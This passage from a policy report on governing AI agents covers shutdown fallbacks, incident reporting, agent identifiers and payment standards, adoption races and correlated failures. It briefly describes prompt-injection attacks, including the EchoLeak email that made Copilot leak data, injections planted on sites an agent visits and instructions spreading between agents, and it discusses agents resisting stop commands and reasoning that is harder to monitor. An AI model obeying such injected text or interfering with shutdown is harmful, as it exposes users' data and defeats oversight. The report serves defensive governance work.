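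4. **Run the prepared fallback.** Before sending the first invitation, the agent set up a short script for this situation. The script now releases the room and prepares a notice.
5. **Tell those affected.** The two invitees learn that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not take place. The user receives a list of what the agent finished and what it left undone.

The script needs email access, which the first step has just removed, so it should have its own permission to email only the people already invited. If the script runs on a separate system, it can also send the notice after the agent crashes.

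Preparing a fallback gets harder as tasks grow. Cancelling a half-finished move between two computer systems may take as much judgement as completing it, and Shavit and colleagues suggest that a second agent might have to do it. That agent could also fail. A simpler approach is to divide long tasks into stages that each end in a safe state, and to test the shutdown at random points within those stages.

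Users should be able to stop part of an agent's work, for example by blocking payments while it continues its research. The agent must not be able to interfere with any command to stop or restrict it. Shavit and colleagues suggest making graceful shutdown on request the agent's highest goal, but acknowledge an exception when it is helping in a life-threatening emergency, where stopping it might do more harm than a malfunction would.

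Deployers should also preserve evidence before they clear the agent's memory. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that text used to manipulate an agent may exist only briefly, before or during the task.

### Who else may stop an agent

Sometimes the user is asleep, unreachable or causing the harm, so Shavit and colleagues want the system deployer and the compute provider to be able to stop an agent too. They suggest that either company could bear some responsibility if it could have stopped serious, continuing harm but didn't.

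The deployer is usually better placed than the compute provider to stop an agent because it can see what the agent is doing and run the fallback. The compute provider may be able to do little more than cut off the machine, which could interrupt other work and leave invitations half sent. The provider is more useful as a backup when the deployer doesn't respond or has lost control.

Affected third parties can often recognise the harm first. A restaurant that receives hundreds of false bookings from one agent needs somewhere to report them, even if it cannot stop the agent. Shavit and colleagues also consider automatic shutdowns modelled on stock-market circuit breakers, which halt trading after a steep fall in prices. A sudden surge of jobs from unknown accounts might trigger such a shutdown.

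Any stop mechanism can also be abused. A business could make false complaints to disable a competitor's agent, or a government could press a provider to shut down agents that help journalists. Companies trying to recognise harmful agents may also start monitoring more of their customers' activity than they need to. Shavit and colleagues ask what restrictions would prevent the policing of harmless or low-stakes use, but leave the question open.

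A code could allow outsiders to trigger only a temporary pause, unless the harm is severe and continuing. Whoever orders the pause would have to record the reason and notify the user promptly, and someone not involved in the decision would hear any appeal. A wrongly paused agent could then resume within hours. Even a short delay might harm the user, so outsiders should have to supply some evidence, such as copies of the false bookings.

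### What to report, to whom and how fast

An incident report helps other companies only if it explains the cause. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it in 2025. Ezell and colleagues found that the public notices described what happened but omitted the logs and system details needed to explain why Copilot complied. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge how well the fix addressed the cause.

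They recommend that a report include:

- the exact version of the model and system;
- the tools involved, and what they let the agent do;
- the parts of the log that bear on the incident, with personal information removed;
- links to public documentation.

Full logs, records of recent changes and access to the system itself can be reserved for investigators who need them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* adds that a report should describe the whole sequence of events that led to the incident and how independently the agent was working. An agent that deletes a file while its user watches presents a different problem from one that deletes it unsupervised overnight. Near misses should be reported too, because they can reveal a fault before it harms anyone.

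Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to immediately report any serious incident they identify, first to the provider (the company that supplied the system), then to any importer or distributor and the authorities. If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use poses a risk, it must report this without undue delay and suspend use.

A voluntary code could extend this to ordinary agents by asking for a prompt warning first and an explanation later. The shop might give affected customers and the agent's supplier only the basic facts on the day it discovers the false refunds, and send a full analysis a few weeks later. If it waited until it understood the cause, the same fault could go on causing false refunds at other shops.

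### Reporting schemes and the cost of going first

Existing schemes for recording AI incidents have gaps. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collect cases from news articles. Both are useful for spotting broad trends, but Ezell and colleagues note that they lack the logs and system details needed to establish causes. Security flaws are recorded separately, and EchoLeak received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CVE wouldn't normally include a case where an agent misunderstood a request and bought a plane ticket.

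The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice asked them to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause. Ezell and colleagues observed at the time that the EU had not yet explained how to do this analysis or what information to use.

Outside such duties, a company has little reason to report first. Suppose ten companies run similar agents and one finds a fault. Publishing the details would cost it $50,000 in staff time and lost customers, but each of the other nine could then avoid a $20,000 accident. They would save $180,000 in total, while the reporting company would gain nothing because it already knows about the fault. If all ten companies published one such report each, each company would spend $50,000 and save $180,000.

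Davies and Bearman describe a similar problem with readable reasoning. Most leading developers seem to value it, but each may hesitate to give up anything to preserve it without assurance that competitors will do the same. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, which drew considerable public scrutiny, but it released the model anyway. Publicity alone may therefore not be enough to change a company's decision.

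A code can reduce the disadvantage of being the first company to report incidents by having all its signatories report the same kinds to a neutral body. For near misses, that body could publish the lesson without naming the company, which would make reporting less embarrassing. Anonymity is harder to justify once an agent has hurt someone, because the injured person needs to know which company to hold responsible.

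## Identifying agents to the outsiders they deal with

People harmed by an agent can complain to the right company only if they know whose agent it was. The deployer's action log may contain this information, but outsiders usually cannot read it. Suppose an agent visits an online shop to buy a coffee grinder. The shop receives page requests much like those from a person's browser. Before shipping, it needs to know whether the customer is an agent, whom the agent acts for, what that person has allowed it to do, and who will pay if the order is a mistake.

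Outsiders need different degrees of certainty about who or what they are dealing with. A bank that receives an order to transfer $20,000 has to know exactly who authorised it. Someone who answers a phone call may only want to know that the caller is an AI system, which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act already treats as information people should have.

Many users make these questions harder to answer by sharing their passwords with agents, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The shop then sees only the customer's account and records the agent's actions as the customer's.

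### Identifiers, certificates and ways to undo a deal

*Visibility into AI Agents* proposes that deployers attach identifiers to what their agents send out. In a request to a website, the identifier could be an extra line in the header, the technical information sent with the request. The simplest kind reveals only that an AI agent was involved. A more specific one points to a particular running agent and to an "agent card", which might list the agent's permissions, test results and the companies behind it. If several victims of a scam report the same identifier, a regulator can look up the deployer and ask it to shut the agent down.

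In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose other shared systems alongside the identifier. They compare these systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that training each driver cannot.

Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, as a number plate and a registry link a car to its owner. Without such a link, one person can pose as thousands. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. The name of that person or company doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only when there is a legal reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

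A certificate attests to a property of the agent, such as which tools it can use or whether it deletes sensitive information afterwards. Its reliability depends on how well the certifier checks. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. There are also some properties that no auditor can yet certify, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule.

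Services could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. If malicious text started spreading between agents, a service could close that entrance while people continued to use the ordinary site. A shared reporting system would help to trace the source. Deployers cannot see what their agents' messages did to somebody else's agent, and an agent that runs on a home computer may have no company monitoring it, so reports from outsiders could be the only warning. The reporting system's operators would have to filter out false reports, which agents can write in large numbers.

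Finally, rollbacks would let someone void an agent's action, as banks already do with fraudulent payments. Shops may resist them, because they can't easily plan stock when customers' agents keep reversing orders. Like guaranteed refunds, easy reversals could also make people careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging users a premium or part of each loss. Rollbacks can't undo physical injuries or an agent's disclosure of secrets.

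### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy the coffee grinder for no more than $100. The user signs in to the shop and approves a token, a digital pass that the agent presents with its requests, instead of giving the agent a password. OAuth, the usual system for issuing these tokens, can restrict a token to certain actions and a short period. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can set narrower limits, such as a single order of up to $100. The agent may connect to the shop through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to tools. MCP relies on OAuth for permissions.

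An agent can sign the orders it sends. Its deployer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software computes each signature from the secret key and the order. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if somebody has altered the signed details. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a scheme for this that an IETF working group is developing.

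The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature and confirms that the token covers the order. A valid signature shows that the order came from someone who holds the deployer's key. The user may still not want this grinder, or someone may have hijacked the agent through prompt injection. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity systems now being built for agents will establish who is seeking access without settling whether to grant it. The shop still has to decide which deployers it trusts and what it will sell to their agents.

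In October 2025, Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which the news site Forkast describes as a cryptographic framework for verifying agents that make payments. Google had launched its Agent Payments Protocol a month earlier. Under Google's protocol, the user signs a record of what the agent may buy.

Suppose the grinder arrives with a plug for the wrong country. If it cost $140, the token shows that the agent exceeded its permission and that the shop should have refused the order. If it cost $90, the signatures are valid and the purchase was within the limits, but the user still has a grinder they can't use. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that linking an agent to a person does not decide who is liable. US law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, but a poor choice by an agent that the user authorised is not obviously fraud. The user may have to rely on the shop's returns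 policy, unless the deployer has promised to refund mistaken purchases.

| Step | Protocol or rule | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the agent limited permission | OAuth | IETF |
| The agent connects to the shop's tools | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation |
| The agent signs the order and the shop checks it | Web Bot Auth (in development) | IETF |
| The agent pays | Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa |
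| The user disputes the order | Returns policies, card rules and consumer law | Shops, card networks and governments |

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

The parts of this system are at different stages. OAuth is long established. Anthropic created MCP and in December 2025 handed it over to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects to the new body.

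The methods for identifying a stranger's agent are less mature. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the subject came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, in working groups on OAuth and on software identity and in an exploratory session on tracing what people delegate to agents. The IETF holds such sessions to find out whether a subject is ready for a working group, so a finished standard on delegation is probably some way off.

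NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper limited the first phase to agents that organisations run on their own systems and left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work, so the first phase does not cover the shop's problem. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) addressed design principles in October. NIST plans to end the project with a practice guide that includes worked examples. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separately sought the views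 of the finance, health care and education sectors.

Starting inside organisations makes sense because a company can register every agent it runs. In an example from Forkast, a company gives its purchasing agent a unique cryptographic identity, a human owner (the head of procurement) and a defined list of tasks. A shop cannot impose any of this on its customers' agents. NIST notes that businesses have little or no control over the identity of consumers' agents and may struggle to tell those agents from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to sign in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but this work is at an early stage.

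*Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists FIDO, the biometrics company iProov and GLEIF, which oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, among the other groups building ways to verify agents and human approval. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, told NIST in March that identity systems do not yet deliver results as detailed as agents and their users expect. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the US government has no unified way to establish AI agents' identities across its agencies (PYMNTS, 2026, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

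### Why one careful company changes little

A spending cap protects a deployer's customers even if no competitor has one. An identifier has no effect until somebody checks it. If 30% of agents carry identifiers, 30% of sites check them, and the two are independent, then the share of encounters covered is:

- 0.30 × 0.30 = 9%;
- at 90% each, 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%.

Treating agents' use of identifiers and sites' checking of them as independent is a simplification. At the lower level, coverage could reach 30% if agents with identifiers dealt only with sites that check, or be zero if they never dealt with those sites. At 90% each, coverage must lie between 80% and 90%, so wide adoption also makes the result more predictable.

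Suppose a deployer that runs 2% of all agents starts attaching identifiers. The share of agents with identifiers rises from 30% to 32%, and coverage rises from 9% to 9.6%. The deployer pays for the whole change, but 70% of sites still ignore its identifiers. A shop that starts checking identifiers on its own initiative has a similar problem, because 70% of the agents that visit it don't have them.

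The shop could refuse agents without identifiers, but at this level of adoption it would turn away most of its agent customers. It would also learn little from a missing identifier. If 1% of agents are malicious and never carry identifiers, and 30% of honest agents do, only about 1.4% of the agents without identifiers are malicious. That share rises to about 9% when 90% of honest agents have identifiers, and to about half at 99%. Refusing unidentified agents therefore becomes more reasonable as more honest ones adopt identifiers.

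Rival identification systems could keep adoption low. Chan and colleagues warn that one company's system might not recognise another's identifiers, and that a dominant company could profit by shutting out competitors this way. A restaurant faces a similar barrier when it cannot move its Yelp profile to Google.

But adopting a common system too early is risky, because a flawed one is hard to replace. The protocol that internet providers use to tell one another where to send traffic does not verify their claims. In 2008 a Pakistani provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out false routing information and brought the site down worldwide. A verifiable version has spread slowly, partly because a provider gains little from switching until many others do. Designers of agent identifiers should therefore plan from the start how everyone will move to a new version.

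### What happened with robots.txt

Since the 1990s, websites have used a text file called robots.txt to list the pages they want crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to avoid. Compliance is voluntary. Well-behaved crawlers read the file first and follow it, but others can ignore it or use a false name to escape a rule aimed at them.

AI crawlers do not always comply with robots.txt, and their compliance has worsened. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but the true share may be higher because no such count can include bots that pass for people.

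For *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues changed the robots.txt instructions on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots therefore seem most likely to comply when the instructions restrict them little, which makes voluntary compliance a poor basis for protecting anything valuable.

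People also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. Google and Perplexity have both said that their tools generally ignore the file when they fetch a page at a user's request. Their position has some logic, since a person using a browser does not have to consult the file either. But site owners who want to keep out automated visitors still get them, and an agent can open far more pages than a person would.

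Another IETF group, AI Preferences, is extending the same approach so that publishers can state whether AI systems may train on their content. Flanagan notes that the group isn't trying to enforce those preferences, authenticate crawlers or detect violations. Web Bot Auth would at least authenticate crawlers, which would stop them from impersonating a trusted company. Sites could then admit signed visitors and restrict the rest. They could enforce this themselves, whereas robots.txt relies on the visitor's goodwill.

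### Surveillance and anonymity

If agents take over much of people's shopping, reading and correspondence, records of where an agent has been will also document its user's life. Governments could misuse these records, as they could misuse monitoring. *Visibility into AI Agents* warns that watching the customers of the few large compute providers would mean watching much of society. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers and people with unpopular ideas, and could help people who want to publish a stranger's address.

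An intermediary could keep users accountable by holding their names, so that a shop knows a real person stands behind the agent without learning who it is. This protects the user from the shop, but thieves and governments would want the intermediary's records. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request the names, and under what conditions. A code that relies on an intermediary has to answer both questions, and should probably require an independent decision before each name is released.

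Another precaution is to give each agent a different identifier at every site, so that shops cannot combine their records. But if an agent defrauds ten shops, neither the shops nor investigators can tell from the identifiers that it was the same agent. The deployer could keep a list that connects the identifiers and search it when a shop reports fraud. Users would then have to trust the deployer, which already knows what the agent did.

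### Forged and stolen identifiers

Cryptography makes a valid signature very hard to forge, so attackers will try to steal keys and tokens instead. NIST warns that many agents carry long-lived keys and tokens that work for anyone who holds them, and that people often leave these unprotected in settings files and logs. Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from theft. A system called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession also requires the agent to prove that it holds a matching secret key, so a stolen token is useless by itself.

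Identifiers can also help attackers choose their targets. Someone who obtains the records attached to an identifier could find out which sites a wealthy user's agent visits and plant a prompt injection there.

A dishonest agent can avoid the system by leaving out its identifier and posing as a person. The picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots are unreliable and will probably become less reliable as AI improves. Identifiers are therefore better at helping honest agents identify themselves than at exposing dishonest ones. A bank that wants to keep out disguised agents has to verify the customer and the transaction, whether or not the visitor identifies itself as an agent.

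### Power for the companies that issue credentials

If large websites accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose among those deployers. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that these deployers might keep excessive logs or offer agents that work poorly in a user's language. A person who runs OpenClaw at home might be unable to use it with any shop, however carefully they have set it up.

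Free credentials would help people who run their own agents. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation, automatically issues free certificates to websites and did much to spread encrypted connections across the web. A similar body could issue identifiers for agents. However, a Let's Encrypt certificate proves only that someone controls a web address, and a bank could learn little from an equally simple agent credential about who will pay for a mistake. The bank would need a verified link to a person, which costs more to provide and gives the issuer more power.

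*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests starting with voluntary standards, to learn where the benefits of identifiers outweigh their drawbacks before any law requires them. It also suggests that courts or regulators could consider compliance with those standards when deciding a user's liability. An agent without an identifier could still use the web, but its user would take on more of the legal risk.

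### Asking for identification only when the stakes are high

Most of these objections are weaker if agents have to identify themselves only for dealings that could do serious harm. *Visibility into AI Agents* gives priority to services such as laboratories that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and to business use over personal use. An agent could then read a public web page anonymously. To buy the coffee grinder, it would need its deployer's signature and a valid payment, and the shop would learn no more about the user than it does from any delivery order. To transfer $20,000, it would need a verified link to the account holder, whom the bank has already had to identify.

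This approach protects the privacy of ordinary browsing and puts the burden of checking on businesses that often check their customers anyway. Wide adoption is also more feasible, because a few thousand banks and chemical suppliers can agree on a system more easily than every website can.

The weakness is that an agent can divide a harmful task among sub-agents whose individual actions look trivial, as with a theft split into small refunds. A restaurant has no reason to ask for identification when someone books a table for two, but it does when it receives 300 bookings in an hour. A code could let businesses ask for a deployer's signature once requests rise far above normal, and require deployers to give all of an agent's sub-agents an identifier that links them to that agent. The restaurant could then report all the false bookings to one company without learning the name of anyone who had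 booked honestly.

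## Pressure to adopt agents early, and failures shared by many systems

Identifiers help outsiders trace harm to the deployer whose agent caused it, but they do much less about harm that no single deployer could have prevented. For example, a company may release an agent before it has finished testing because a rival has done the same. Many companies' agents may also stop working at the same time, even if each company tested its own properly.

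### The adoption race

An adoption race is competition that pushes organisations to use agents before anyone has properly checked them. Shavit and colleagues expect such races because an agent can do well on average but still fail in rare, important cases that a company in a hurry can miss or ignore.

In one example, a group of software firms can use agents that write code very quickly but occasionally leave a serious security flaw in it. One firm thinks, perhaps wrongly, that a competitor is adding features faster because it has stopped having people review this code. The firm stops its own reviews because it is afraid of losing customers. Once the others follow, all their products are open to serious attacks, though each firm would have preferred to go slower.

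A simple game shows why good intentions are not enough. Two firms each choose between adopting an agent early and waiting until they have checked it. The payoffs are invented, and the firm's own payoff is listed first.

| | Rival waits | Rival adopts early |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm adopts early** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival waits, the firm gets 4 by adopting early and 3 by waiting. If the rival adopts early, the firm gets 2 by adopting early and 1 by waiting. Either way, the firm gets 1 more by adopting early. Both firms therefore adopt early and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both waited.

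A code that asks both firms to wait changes this only if a firm expects a penalty of more than 1 for breaking it. The penalty could be lost customers, the loss of a certificate or a fine. It must be larger if some breaches go unnoticed. If a firm expects others to discover a breach only a quarter of the time, the penalty on discovery must be more than 4.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the same problem among companies that develop AI. They list five things that make cooperation more likely:

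- more confidence that others will cooperate;
- a larger gain when everyone cooperates;
- a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone;
- a smaller gain for a company that takes advantage of the others;
- a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

A firm in the game above will not wait just because it is confident that its rival will. If it believes its rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*, and adopting early is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p*. Early adoption is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so a meeting where the firms assured each other of their caution would not change what they do.

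### When waiting pays

The game's payoffs don't fit some markets. Suppose many customers leave a firm whose agent makes mistakes, so that a firm that adopts early alone gets 2.5 instead of 4. Adopting early is then worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*, and waiting is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. A code could work without a penalty in such a market, because each firm only needs good evidence that the other is waiting, and published test results might be enough.

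But customers can reward reliability only if they can see it. Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers will know much about the safety of complex AI systems. A security flaw may go unnoticed in a product for years, and the people it harms may not be customers.

Being first may also be worth less than companies think. A firm that enters a market later can learn from the leader's mistakes, copy some of its research and find out what the law will require. Askell and colleagues cite arguments that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their own analysis covers "more pessimistic scenarios".

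Firms also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm waits as long as the other does, but if either adopts early, both adopt every new agent early from then on. A firm that values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before gets 3/(1 − *d*) by always waiting and 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) by adopting early now. Waiting is at least as good when *d* is one half or more, a fairly easy condition for a company that plans to stay in business. But the threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the breach, and competitors cannot see a company's internal code review. The threat is also weak if a single early release would give one firm a lasting lead.

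Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not usually race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers have made unsafe products expensive to sell. They also compare two American schemes of self-regulation. Observers generally consider the nuclear industry's inspection body more successful than the chemical industry's programme, perhaps because a government regulator can back the nuclear scheme with sanctions. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view about agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They expect private companies to do too little about many shared risks without common rules.

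### Signs of haste in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases are better evidence of missing checks than of competitive pressure to release agents early. IMDA reports that OpenClaw had weak security at launch, but this may only mean that its developers had little time or experience, whatever their competitors were doing. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 happened during tests, so they are weak evidence about early release.

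OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor. This release fits the game better, because no developer can be sure that its competitors would give up anything to keep reasoning readable. Even in this case, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much competition influenced the decision.

A code could produce better evidence by asking signatories to record each time they shorten a test or drop a human review, and why. Few companies would publicly admit that they did so because a competitor had launched a product. They might tell a neutral body in confidence, and that body could then report how often companies gave competition as the reason.

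### One hundred firms

Correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time from a shared cause, can happen even when firms don't rush to adopt agents. If 100 firms each use agents that fail on 1% of days, every failure could have a separate cause, or a single fault could stop all the agents at once.

| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate that each firm measures | 1% of days | 1% of days |
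| Average number of firms failing per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which no firm fails | 37% | 99% |
| Days on which five or more firms fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Days on which all 100 firms fail | Practically none | 1%, or three to four days a year |

A firm cannot tell from its own tests whether its failures share a cause with those of other firms, but two firms have a much better chance of finding out if they compare the dates of their failures. If each firm fails on about one day in 100, both would fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days if the causes were separate, and about once in 100 days if the cause were shared. A year of records from each would therefore probably settle the question, and the firms would not have to reveal what went wrong. The method is less useful for a shared fault that appears once in ten years, which could do the most damage because nobody would have prepared for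 it.

The difference matters because people plan their fallbacks for ordinary days. In Shavit and colleagues' hypothetical example, loan-approval chatbots normally fail 1% of the time, and the lender keeps a few staff to handle those cases. If the lender gets 10,000 applications a day and one person can process 20, five people can handle the usual 100 failures. On a day when all the chatbots fail, the lender would need 500 people. An employee who asked for more staff would find it hard to justify the cost, because the daily figures give no evidence that such a day will come.

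Fallbacks shared between firms have the same weakness. A contractor with 100 clients and enough emergency staff for three of them could meet demand on 98% of days if the clients' systems failed for separate reasons. If a shared cause made all the systems fail at once, the contractor would have to turn away 97 clients each time.

### Why separate agents fail together

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, because leading models are so expensive to train. An update that made one of these models misread dates would affect every agent running on it. Developers who train on the same public text can also give their models the same bias. For example, all their agents might omit the same news article from their recommendations. Even agents that run on very different models may depend on the same payment service, login system or power supply. A malicious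 prompt that works on one model also often works on others with similar training.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested whether mixing agents, models and programming languages would prevent shared mistakes. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Five coding agents, using 23 models between them, wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases.

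The researchers ran those 48 programs on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and the human programmers of 1986 had shared mistakes too. Changing the model therefore does not remove causes of failure that lie in the task. A hundred shops that copy one vaguely worded refund policy may all make the same wrong refunds, whichever models they use.

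*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions that each had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some overlap is natural, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. Buying the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore give a firm less variety than it expects.

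*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Even forecasters with nothing in common would therefore have highly correlated errors.

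Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Twenty employers ranked the same applicants for the same job, each using a randomly chosen language model, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. With random rankings, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Part of the difference is reasonable, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly with every employer. The harm falls on suitable applicants whom the models misjudge, because no other employer corrects the mistake.

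### How much a second supplier helps

Variety still helps. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131, and about 68% of the possible trios had no failures. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study in which a majority vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent. A firm that adds a second model should therefore measure how often both models fail together, rather than multiply their failure rates.

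Using different models makes the whole market less likely to fail at once, but doesn't reduce the average number of failures. If 50 of the 100 firms moved to a second model that failed independently of the first, half the market would fail on about 2% of days, and all of it on one day in 10,000. An average of one firm per day would still fail. Most people would prefer this arrangement, because customers of a failed firm could turn to one that was still working.

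A single firm has less reason to care. If the second model fails on 1.2% of days instead of 1%, the firm that chooses it has more failures, while much of the benefit goes to everybody else. It may win some customers on days when its competitors are down, but it cannot count on that. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a more general 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring method can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off.

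A code can set stricter requirements for each firm's fallback than for its choice of model. The fallback should run without the model, login system and cloud service that the agent uses, and the firm should test this by switching all three off. Critical users could also install model updates on different days, so that the first few users discover a fault before it reaches the others. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because delay would leave the later users exposed.

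Joint exercises could test what a single firm's drill leaves out. For example, the 100 firms could pretend for two hours that the model they share is unavailable. When they all call their shared contractor, it might find that it has promised the same 30 people to everyone. A drill by one firm alone would have gone smoothly, because the 30 people would have been free. Repeating the joint exercise every year would take each firm a few hours of staff time.

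Somebody also has to know which firms depend on which models. A bank may buy agents from three suppliers without realising that all three run on the same model. A code can require suppliers to disclose this, and Hammond and colleagues recommend documents that map how datasets, models and products connect. But a single bank could only map its own suppliers. A financial regulator could combine every bank's map and notice if, for example, 80% of lending relied on one developer. The regulator should check how the models behave as well as who makes them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues for estimating how similar models are from their behaviour and comparing that estimate with how they fail.

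### Errors that spread from agent to agent

Agents can also turn a small fault into a large one by acting on each other's work. In IMDA's example, one agent in a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and later agents treat it as real and order far too much or too little.

Hammond and colleagues measured how information decays in such a chain. They took 100 news articles, used GPT-4 to write ten factual questions about each, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions from the new text. Its score fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. These are old models, and some of the prompts asked for changes such as a humorous tone, so a current agent passing on a stock figure would probably do much better. Even with a lower error rate, a long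 enough chain can still do damage. Deployers can reduce it by having each agent check important facts against the original record instead of the previous agent's version.

Attacks can also spread from one agent to another. Hammond and colleagues describe simulations by other researchers in which harmful instructions spread from one manipulated image through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would reach a million. A deployer can limit what its agents accept from other agents and forward to them, but it can't see whether the same image has reached 40 other companies. To learn that, it depends on someone collecting reports from all of them.

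Speed makes this kind of failure harder to stop. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

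Either bookseller could have prevented the second case by setting a maximum price. A code can ask deployers to set such limits, including on how often and by how much an agent may change a price. In fast markets, a trading firm that slows down alone may lose business to quicker competitors, and if it stops trading during a crash, the others keep selling. An exchange can slow or halt all the firms at once because every trade passes through it.

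Testing before release would find some of these problems, but IMDA notes that testing gets harder once agents work across companies, because no company can inspect all the systems involved. Hammond and colleagues add that developers may refuse to test their agents together for fear of exposing commercial secrets. They suggest that governments could help, for instance through their AI safety institutes. A government body could run the agents in a closed environment and give each developer only the results about its own product.

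### Higher prices without an agreement

When competing shops' agents settle on higher prices without communicating, economists call it tacit collusion. Older pricing software may have done the same. After German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, according to research that Hammond and colleagues cite. A later version of this research found an increase only where every local competitor had adopted the software.

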